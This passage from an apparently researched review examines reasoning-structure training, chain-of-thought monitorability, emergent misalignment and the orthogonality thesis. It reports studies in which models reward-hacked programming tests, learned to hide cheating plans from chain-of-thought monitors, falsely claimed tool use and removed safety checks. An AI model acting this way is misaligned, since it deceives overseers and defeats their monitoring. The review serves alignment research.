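Jiang and colleagues represented whole chains of thought as trees and tested whether their shape predicted correct answers. For each of five reasoning models and four benchmarks, they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart from their trees. For the 32-billion-weight R1-Distill model, the network was right 75.4% of the time on average, compared with 69.8% for a prediction based on length alone and 50% for guessing. The gain over length was largest on MMLU-Pro, at 7 to 15 points across the five models, and was less than 2 points on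 programming problems.

The researchers found that too much or too little branching could lead to errors. Some wrong answers followed trees with many branches at one point or repeated work on one step. Others followed an almost straight path to a late step, or a jump over several steps. Some well-formed trees also led to wrong answers because the model had misread the question, while some correct answers came from guessing or brute force. Rewarding more verification would therefore be too crude, and even a good score for the tree's shape would need a separate check on the content of the steps.

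Jiang and colleagues then used tree scores to choose the best of ten answers to difficult programming problems. With R1-Distill, the chosen answers were correct 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a process reward model and 56.9% for picking the shortest answer. These percentages imply a test of about 65 problems, so the lead over the process reward model was about four problems, and with QwQ-32B it was about one. The comparison also favoured trees, because the tree classifier was trained on an earlier version of the same benchmark, while the process reward model was designed for mathematics.

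The LCoT2Tree paper didn't use tree scores as a training reward. If a developer did, a model might learn to write "Wait" more often, because LCoT2Tree uses such words to split reasoning into separate thoughts. A score learned from one subject might also work poorly on another, because the usual shape of a solution varies with the subject. The network could tell mathematics from graduate-level science 83.5% of the time using only the trees.

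### When the steps have nothing to do with the problem

These methods assume that a model learns from what the steps mean. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested that assumption with mazes. They trained small models from scratch, each with about 380 million weights, to find a path through a 30 by 30 grid. Their training examples included records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* explores first the cells n with the lowest value of

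f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The records list each cell that the algorithm considers and each one it finishes with. Unlike English prose, they have an exact meaning, so a program can check every step. It rejects a record that goes through a wall, for instance, or returns to a finished cell.

One group of models learned from mazes with correct solutions and the correct search records. Another learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with each search record taken from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved after training on 500,000 examples.

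| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Cave-like | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped records solved at least as many mazes, although none of the records they wrote was valid for the maze being solved. The records still helped, since a model trained on loop-free mazes without records solved only 10% of them.

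In a smaller experiment, however, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues mixed a modest share of swapped records with correct ones, and recovered as that share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the records more valid either. The model trained on correct records for mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of that type, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on loop-free mazes kept nearly all its records valid as it improved, so the decline isn't inevitable.

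A maze solver that has never seen ordinary language is a poor model of a chatbot, which learns the usual meanings of words during pretraining. The researchers report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, but they acknowledge that this test is harder to interpret because the model's training history is unknown. Their experiments show at least that readable, correct intermediate text can improve a model's answers for reasons other than its readability or correctness.

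### Content, length and structure

Wang and Reid seem to contradict Li and colleagues' findings by arguing that content matters and length doesn't. They compared pairs of responses from the same model to the same question that followed the same plan but differed in length. On MATH500, the longer response was on average 0.5 points less accurate for 13 reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, but 1.9 points more accurate for five models in that series.

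When the longer response did better, its extra text was more likely to contain checks. Text that only restated things made no difference. Wang and Reid count checking as content, but Gandhi and colleagues treat it as a habit of reasoning. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from such differences in definition.

| | What stays the same | What changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Most of the wording | Order and connection of steps | Heavy damage removes the benefit |
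| Gandhi and colleagues | The game and the later training | Presence of four habits | The habits help even in wrong solutions |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Order within each search record | Which maze the record describes | Irrelevant records train well |
| Wang and Reid | Plan or calculations | Amount of wording | Extra words alone add little |

The maze experiment is consistent with the shuffling experiment. A swapped record is still an orderly search of a different maze, whereas shuffling breaks the order within a solution. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't train models on shuffled records, so their results don't show whether order matters in mazes too.

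The results on padding seem harder to reconcile, but a difference in training may explain them. Irrelevant records helped the maze models, which had learned from 500,000 examples that paired such records with correct solutions. Wang and Reid found that adding fluent but irrelevant text to concise reasoning didn't help, but their models had no practice in using such padding.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the meaning an English reader finds in them. A model may use its tokens to carry information from one stage of a calculation to the next, and that use needn't match their English meaning. Training could then improve the answers and make the tokens more useful to the model without making the text a better argument.

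Researchers disagree about why structured examples work. Li and colleagues think models learn to reflect, revise and check. Valmeekam and colleagues doubt that the readable argument causes the improvement. There is good evidence that training on orderly solutions helps in mathematics, but better answers don't prove that the model follows the argument it writes.

### Beyond checkable problems

Every benchmark in these experiments has answers that a program can check. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common sense, is among the closest to ordinary argument. Longer versions of the correct reasoning lowered accuracy on StrategyQA in two of the four model families that Wang and Reid tested, although they helped in mathematics. None of the experiments scored essays, policy advice or moral arguments, where people may disagree about which considerations count.

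None of them measured refusal after training on structure either. Li and colleagues did check other abilities for side effects. After they trained their model on 17,000 of R1's solutions, its score for following instructions fell only from 78.7 to 77.8, while its score on mathematics problems in several languages fell from 42.3 to 33.7. The training evidently affected the two abilities differently, so these scores can't be used to predict whether the model would still refuse harmful requests.

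The nearest evidence is Yan and colleagues' comparison of careful and careless solutions, but the careless ones may also have taught dishonesty. Testing Li and colleagues' shuffled and unshuffled models on harmful requests would better isolate the effect of structure, because the two sets of training examples differed only in the order of their steps.

### Rewarding the appearance of good reasoning

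A grader of structure sees the text that a model writes, not the process that produced its answer. Suppose a developer adds a structure score to the usual reward:

reward = correctness + λ × structure

where λ sets the weight of the structure score. A model could earn more by reasoning better, or by writing a more impressive account of an answer it had already chosen. It might guess that a lamp's bulb is faulty because bulbs usually are, then write all five steps, including a test with a new bulb that nobody carried out. It would get full marks for structure and for the correct answer. Training would reinforce the invented account as well as the guess.

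This would also make the model harder to supervise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains how an automated monitor can read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour. The chain may reveal things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. But if training also rewards the chain for looking sound, the model may learn to keep them out of the chain too.

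Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it often stated its plan to cheat in its chain of thought. When they penalised chains that a monitor flagged as suspicious, the model eventually learned to hide the plan and kept cheating. They penalised signs of cheating rather than poor structure, but in both cases a grader scores the chain, and the model can satisfy the grader by changing only the text.

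Developers can create this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how automated graders read the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. So some exposure to graders may do little harm, but a reward designed to improve the chain of thought would apply much more consistent pressure.

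Other evidence about reinforcement learning is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, however, the chains of thought became shorter during training and monitoring worked less well. By September 2026, OpenAI was hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. It also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing that month, was harder to monitor, so developers can't assume that results from earlier models still hold.

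OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argues that a model will find it harder to hide something from a monitor if it can't easily shape its chain of thought. But rewarding the model for good-looking chains would give it practice at shaping them.

A developer could avoid some of this risk by scoring only the argument the model presents to the user, much as DeepSeek did with R1's helpfulness reward. This would train the model to give well-structured explanations, but not necessarily to reason that way, and it might still affect the chain of thought indirectly.

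A grader could also test whether the steps influence the answer. It could change the observation in step 5 of the lamp argument to "a new bulb stays dark too" and let the model continue. A model that followed its own argument would stop blaming the bulb alone. Lanham and colleagues used edits of this kind in 2023 to measure faithfulness. Rewarding models for passing such a test would favour reasoning that determines the answer, but the test would cover only the steps that the grader edited. The developer would still need to check that the model remained easy to monitor, and could use the datasets and code that OpenAI has published from its own monitoring tests.

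## Whether training on bad work changes a model's values

Research on emergent misalignment has found that narrow training on bad work can make a model hostile, deceptive or reckless on unrelated subjects. This suggests that the quality of a model's work and its values are not independent. "Values" here means the aims and standards that show in a model's answers across many subjects, which is what the emergent misalignment experiments measure. Some of the experiments on structure also trained models on bad work, using solutions with wrong answers or random digits, but they measured only the effect on the models' mathematics.

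### Insecure code, and the same code for a lesson

Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. A judge model rated each of these responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

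In the original study by Betley and colleagues, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The 6% figure is the fairer estimate, because Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 questions in advance but chose the eight afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out.

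A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. In the decisive control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flaws alone can't have caused it, since both sets of answers contained them. The stated purpose changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it, because adding a vulnerability to a stranger's program is careless or malicious, but supplying one for a security course is helpful.

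Probability theory makes this reasoning more exact. Suppose training works as if the model were inferring what kind of author would write the examples. Each example then changes the odds that the author is malicious:

new odds = old odds × P(code | malicious author) / P(code | honest author)

If a malicious author hid a flaw in 50% of programs and an honest one left a flaw in 5% (invented numbers), each insecure example would multiply the odds that the author is malicious rather than honest by 10. If a teacher had asked for the flaw, both authors would supply it nearly every time, so each example would barely change the odds. An incompetent author would also write insecure code, but six thousand programs that work well apart from their flaws don't look like an incompetent author's work.

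The control doesn't fully separate implied intent from a simpler explanation. A model that already follows instructions will write insecure code when a teacher asks for it, so the teaching examples give it little to learn, and less training pressure could mean less misalignment of any kind.

The control has also failed in a smaller model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. Internally, the first training step did favour misaligned answers slightly more with the insecure code than with the teaching version. But a 14-billion-weight model may be too small to test the control well, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code consistently misaligned only the largest open models they tried.

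### Wrong answers that harm nobody

Wrong answers to sums are a better test than insecure code of whether poor work alone can change a model's values, because they usually can't hurt the user. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested both errors that can hurt the user and errors that usually can't. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

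Training on wrong answers caused substantial misalignment, to a similar degree across subjects, and training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Harmful content is evidently not necessary, since the mathematics errors had much the same effect as the medical ones. However, the errors were deliberate, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to get the answers wrong.

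Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written data, including 5,039 poor mathematics solutions, which were the closest match to flawed but well-meant reasoning. They found less than 1% misalignment after excluding models that had become incoherent. This suggests that honest mistakes do little to change a model's values. However, incoherence appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps, so the models that remained may have learned little from the solutions.

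Human writing may also affect a model less than model-written answers do, whatever the writer intended. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably misalign models, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. We therefore can't conclude that human mathematics errors have a weak effect only because they are honest mistakes.

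Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, came closer to separating mistakes from lies. They had Qwen3.6-27B answer school mathematics problems incorrectly, then rewrite its answers three times to make them worse. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. The pattern was the same for trivia, cooking and sports.

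The researchers attribute the rise to the model's disbelief in the answers it was trained on, measured by how much less probability it gave to the trained answer than to the correct one. After training, the models wrote wrong answers but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice questions. But the least believable solutions in this experiment were also the most nonsensical, so the nonsense could have caused the rise instead.

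In a second experiment, the researchers produced two sets of examples for each of 12 recent events, both asserting the same false outcome. For one set, they told the model writing the examples to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the outcome was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The examples based on a coherent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Across events, models whose internal activity still favoured the truth more strongly became more misaligned.

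A false statement is an honest mistake if its author believed it, and a model can only use its own knowledge to infer whether the author did. On this reading, training a model to assert what it represents as false trains it to lie. That would explain why the same false claim can have different effects, although the two datasets also differed in wording.

Training on errors that look worse does not reliably cause more misalignment. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones, partly because their grader set absurd answers aside as incoherent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training on subtle errors in mathematics, code and medicine often made models about as dishonest as training on severe errors did, and sometimes more so. A model may still be able to identify a subtle error as wrong.

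A developer who wants to teach a model the structure of reasoning might train it on solutions with wrong answers, as several experiments did, assuming the model will learn the structure and ignore the rest. It would be prudent to test such a model for dishonesty as well as accuracy, in case the wrong answers also changed its values.

### Permitting the hack

Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, gives the model practice at bad work without anyone writing bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to hack in the kind of environment the company used for real training could also become misaligned in other situations. Telling the model during training that the hack was allowed reduced this wider misalignment.

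The reframing resembles the teaching control. A model that uses a hack with the developer's permission is complying rather than cheating, so practising the hack is less likely to make the model behave like a cheat elsewhere. Reframing can therefore train a behaviour without also training the character that the behaviour would otherwise suggest.

OpenAI found that reward hacking spread more narrowly, to behaviours that resemble cheating on a test more than praising a dictator does. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But it claimed to have used tools it didn't have, and removed safety checks that got in the way of its task, more often than a copy trained under a stricter grader.

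Reframing also works in supervised fine-tuning, where researchers call it inoculation prompting. The developer adds a phrase to every training example, naming or requesting the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the phrase "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on three narrow datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

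One reason this could work is that it lowers the training loss on bad examples. The usual loss on an answer to which the model gives probability p is −ln p. Suppose a model would write a certain insecure answer with a probability of 1% by default but 50% when a phrase in the prompt tells it to be evil. The loss is 4.6 without the phrase and 0.7 with it, so with the phrase the model has less to learn from the example and less pressure to change its default behavior. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the outcome as tying the trait to the phrase instead of to the model's ordinary context.

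Prompts other than the inoculation phrase can also bring out the unwanted behaviour. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the evil-assistant phrase still gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts best at bringing back the behaviour produced internal activity most similar to what the original phrase produced. So a model can pass ordinary tests despite having learned the unwanted character.

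Calling the assistant evil may be riskier than giving it permission for the bad behaviour. Calling it evil confirms the bad character and relies on confining that character to one context. When the behaviour is permitted, it is weaker evidence of a bad character, so there should be less to confine. This gives a developer who wants a model to study faulty proofs a reason to label them as faulty, or have a user ask for them, rather than present them as sincere answers.

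### A learned persona

The intent implied by code can affect a model's behavior in other areas only if the model has some general representation of who is speaking. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into recurring features. They searched 2.1 million features in GPT-4o for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona".

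Adding activity along this feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad work strengthens the characters most likely to produce it, so the model also picks up their other behavior.

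OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that training on bad advice also weakens features linked to the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring the most affected feature brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested. The model's original character therefore seems to remain available after the training.

Retraining results suggest that training on bad work changes which character a model adopts by default, rather than erasing its earlier values. A copy of GPT-4o that became misaligned after training on insecure code recovered almost completely after retraining on 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on 120 examples of correct health advice instead left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, though that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. If the model had lost its earlier values, it could hardly have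 relearned them from so few examples.

Emergent misalignment is more than the weakened refusal that can follow training on harmless reasoning data. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the standard one.

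Nadaf tested the persona account in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by blocking part of the model's internal activity during training. He had the model read identical answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and used the differences in its activity to identify a small persona subspace. Blocking this subspace throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace matters, but doesn't separate the narrow habit of giving bad advice from the broader character.

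*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that training would change a model's character instead of one habit because adjusting the character lowers the training loss faster than learning the habit alone. A model's characters depend on its pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and asked them to choose between two actions for an AI in scenarios about risks such as deception and resisting shutdown. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

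If the persona account is right, a developer can improve reasoning without changing values only if the training examples don't suggest a different kind of author. Good examples might even make a model safer. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, careful mathematics solutions made most of the models safer and careless ones made them more harmful, as we would expect if careful work suggested a conscientious author.

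### Generalisation by similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona obscures an ordinary process. A model trained on one kind of question will behave similarly on questions that it represents similarly. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each lay from the average training question in the activations of the original model:

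distance = 1 − cosine(question, average training question)

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. So the damage was greatest on questions close to the training data, and the distance could be measured in advance. Single answers are less predictable than this correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each model's best layer.

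Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also cut misalignment by about half on average. The researchers' data included answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are neither wrong nor harmful, but training on them can still misalign a model.

One argument against the persona account comes from comparing models trained on insecure code with the same models told to be evil. If both had acquired a general evil character, distance should have been equally correlated with harmfulness in both. The table gives the correlation for each.

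| | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

Olmo showed no real difference, so the contrast depends on the other three models. The contrast also rules out only a persona that is equally active everywhere. A persona could be strongest in settings that resemble the ones where the model learned it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a pattern that fits either view. After training on wrong career advice, a 7-billion-parameter model was most often misaligned on questions about safety and harm, but it was also misaligned on questions about its outlook and everyday life.

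A more serious limitation is that this distance depends only on the questions. Wang and colleagues trained one model on correct answers and another on wrong answers to the same questions. The two training sets would be the same distance from any test question, but only the wrong answers caused misalignment. Similarity therefore helps predict where misalignment will appear, but something about the answers must determine whether it appears at all.

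*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares examples by how they would change a model's weights, which takes the answers into account. It calculates the update that each secure or insecure program would cause and compares it with the updates from a misaligned model's harmful answers. When one program of each kind was compared, the insecure program's update was more similar to those from the harmful answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. The code and the harmful answers have little in common on the surface, so the similarity must have a less obvious source. One possibility is the character they imply.

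Under the similarity account, flawed algebra in reasoning training should do limited damage to a model's values, because algebra problems are probably very different from questions about how to treat people. Flawed work in other subjects is more of a concern, particularly exercises in weighing a moral conflict, which are much more similar to those questions. But Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern may differ in reinforcement learning.

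### Overtraining

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is mostly a result of training for too long. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, separately on insecure and secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the one trained on secure code on 240 unfinished sentences. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust, the version trained on secure code said it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

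Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, were consistently misaligned in two training runs. Three other models were misaligned in one run. On average, the last version saved during training that showed no significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% in one run and all of it in the other by step 8 of 40, but Qwen3-235B had learned only 75% in one run.

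Researchers outside OpenAI can't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained it at 3% of the usual learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance, which is good evidence that learning the task can be partly separated from the change in values during training.

Early stopping may also delay the visible signs of a change in values more than it prevents the change. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the model trained on secure code, but the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although their behavioural test still detected nothing at that level.

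The overtraining account is compatible with either the persona or the similarity account, because it concerns when misalignment appears, while they concern what the model has learned and where it shows. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment harder to separate from the task when they trained on medical data. They attribute this to the data being closer in meaning to the conduct they tested. In 33% of those cases, early stopping did not prevent untruthfulness.

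If overtraining is the main cause, a developer could protect a model's values by making small updates and stopping once its reasoning stops improving. This is easier with insecure code, which a capable model learns in a few steps, than with difficult mathematics, where the gains may continue for thousands of steps. In a run that long, the developer would have to keep testing for changes in the model's behavior while its reasoning was still improving.

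## Whether standards of good reasoning are neutral between values

Training on bad work can change a model's values, but the cause may be the examples rather than reasoning itself. A developer who removed every bad example and rewarded only good reasoning could still shift the model's values if good reasoning favours some values over others. So it matters whether people with different values could agree on what counts as good reasoning.

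### The case for neutrality

The thief's argument about the stolen bank card had the same structure as the argument about the lamp and got the same score, which suggests that good reasoning can serve any aim. The general argument for this view goes roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning can assess whether a belief is well supported and whether an action is a good means to an end.
2. It can't determine which ends to pursue for their own sake. Those come from somewhere else, such as desire, upbringing or training.
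3. So the same standards of reasoning apply whatever a person's ends are.

The classic source is David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that wouldn't work. If you want to drink from a bottle because you think it holds water, but it holds bleach, reasoning can correct you. But Hume said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

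Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). The only final goal of a machine far more intelligent than any person might be to count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

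The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action by themselves. Even if some can, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom also makes the thesis easier to defend by using "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguishes it from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, so Bostrom counts him as intelligent. The orthogonality thesis therefore can't establish that all good reasoning is neutral between values, because it leaves out any part of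 good reasoning that might favor some values over others.

### Possible minds and trained ones

Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, not which ones training will produce. He says that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might be difficult in practice. Two properties can also vary independently in principle and still be correlated in fact. For example, a person of any height can have any eye colour, but most tall people in a particular country might have blue eyes.

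*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some writers exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by defending the claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more modest reading, on which training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have any other particular final goal. This is enough to justify caution, but it doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is.

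*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is a good reason to expect the two to be connected in animals, and Bostrom would agree that evolved creatures probably care about things like food, injury and offspring. But he points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Language models learn from text written by people, so they may pick up some human values along with human knowledge. That would make certain combinations of ability and values more likely without ruling out the others.

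### Kant and the false promise

Immanuel Kant held that reason bears on which ends to pursue. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarise him as holding that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are more motivated to do it.

Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone in need of money did the same. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could borrow money this way. Because the man's principle is self-defeating as a rule for everyone, Kant concludes that acting on it is contrary to reason.

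A follower of Hume can reply that the borrower doesn't want everyone to make false promises. He wants to be an exception, which is selfish but not contradictory. Kant needs a further premise, that a reason is good for one person only if everyone could act on it. They disagree about whether this premise belongs to reasoning or morality. A grader who counted it as part of reasoning would mark the borrower's reasoning down, while one who checked only his beliefs and his plan would find nothing wrong.

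Even if Kant is right that a fully rational being would recognise moral requirements, a developer can't rely on reason to make a model moral. Bostrom argues that an agent might be very good at planning and still lack the faculty needed to recognise those requirements. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics would train planning without necessarily training that faculty.

### Intelligence that can question its goals

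Müller and Cannon accept that skill at achieving a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence, can serve any goal. They doubt that the same is true of general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about such a program suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that a bribe would help. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think any line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't would be arbitrary.

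Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider such thoughts and still reject them. Suppose a machine that wants only to make paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its present goal. It would switch in unusual cases, for example if a more powerful machine promised it a huge number of paperclips for doing so.

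More intelligence needn't make a machine more likely to accept a moral claim. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe false claims, and if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal.

Häggström acknowledges that this reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his defence partly assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which it needs to prove.

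His reply works best for an agent with a single clear goal. A language model that has learned to be helpful, honest and harmless has several aims, which can conflict. It could use one aim to criticise another, as people do, and change its priorities without discovering any objective moral truth.

### Stepping back

Some AI safety researchers worry that reasoning training could encourage this kind of reflection. Long tasks require a model to notice when an approach is failing, return to the larger goal and try something else, as a mathematician does when abandoning one method of proof for another. This skill is useful in almost every task, so a model might learn it in a very general form and apply it to its values too.

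Reflection is most useful when it would change what a reasoner does next. If a model follows its developer's instructions only because it has never examined why it does so, reflecting on this might change its behaviour, so a model that was very good at reflection would do it. It might find that its values conflict, try to make them consistent, and end up with priorities that nobody intended.

This argument has four uncertain steps: long tasks require the skill, the skill generalises widely, it extends to the model's own values, and reflection then changes those values for the worse. If each step had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance. People are a partial counterexample, since they are good at changing tactics but often go years without reconsidering what they want from life.

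Revising a plan also differs from revising a value. Someone who gives up on a method of proof can judge the alternatives by whether they solve the problem. A final goal doesn't serve a larger goal, so the skill of changing methods doesn't supply a standard for replacing it. Consistency can still require some change in a person's values. Someone who believes they must never break a promise and must always save a life when they can will have to qualify one of these rules if they ever conflict, but consistency doesn't determine which one.

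### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find and take the steps that achieve an aim, good or bad. Practical wisdom also requires good character, because a person with bad aims reasons from the wrong starting point. On this view, the thief with the stolen card is clever but doesn't deliberate well.

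A defender of neutrality could accept all of this and say that practical wisdom is just cleverness combined with good values. If so, a developer could train cleverness and values separately. But the two may not be fully separable, because people's values affect what they treat as relevant while they reason.

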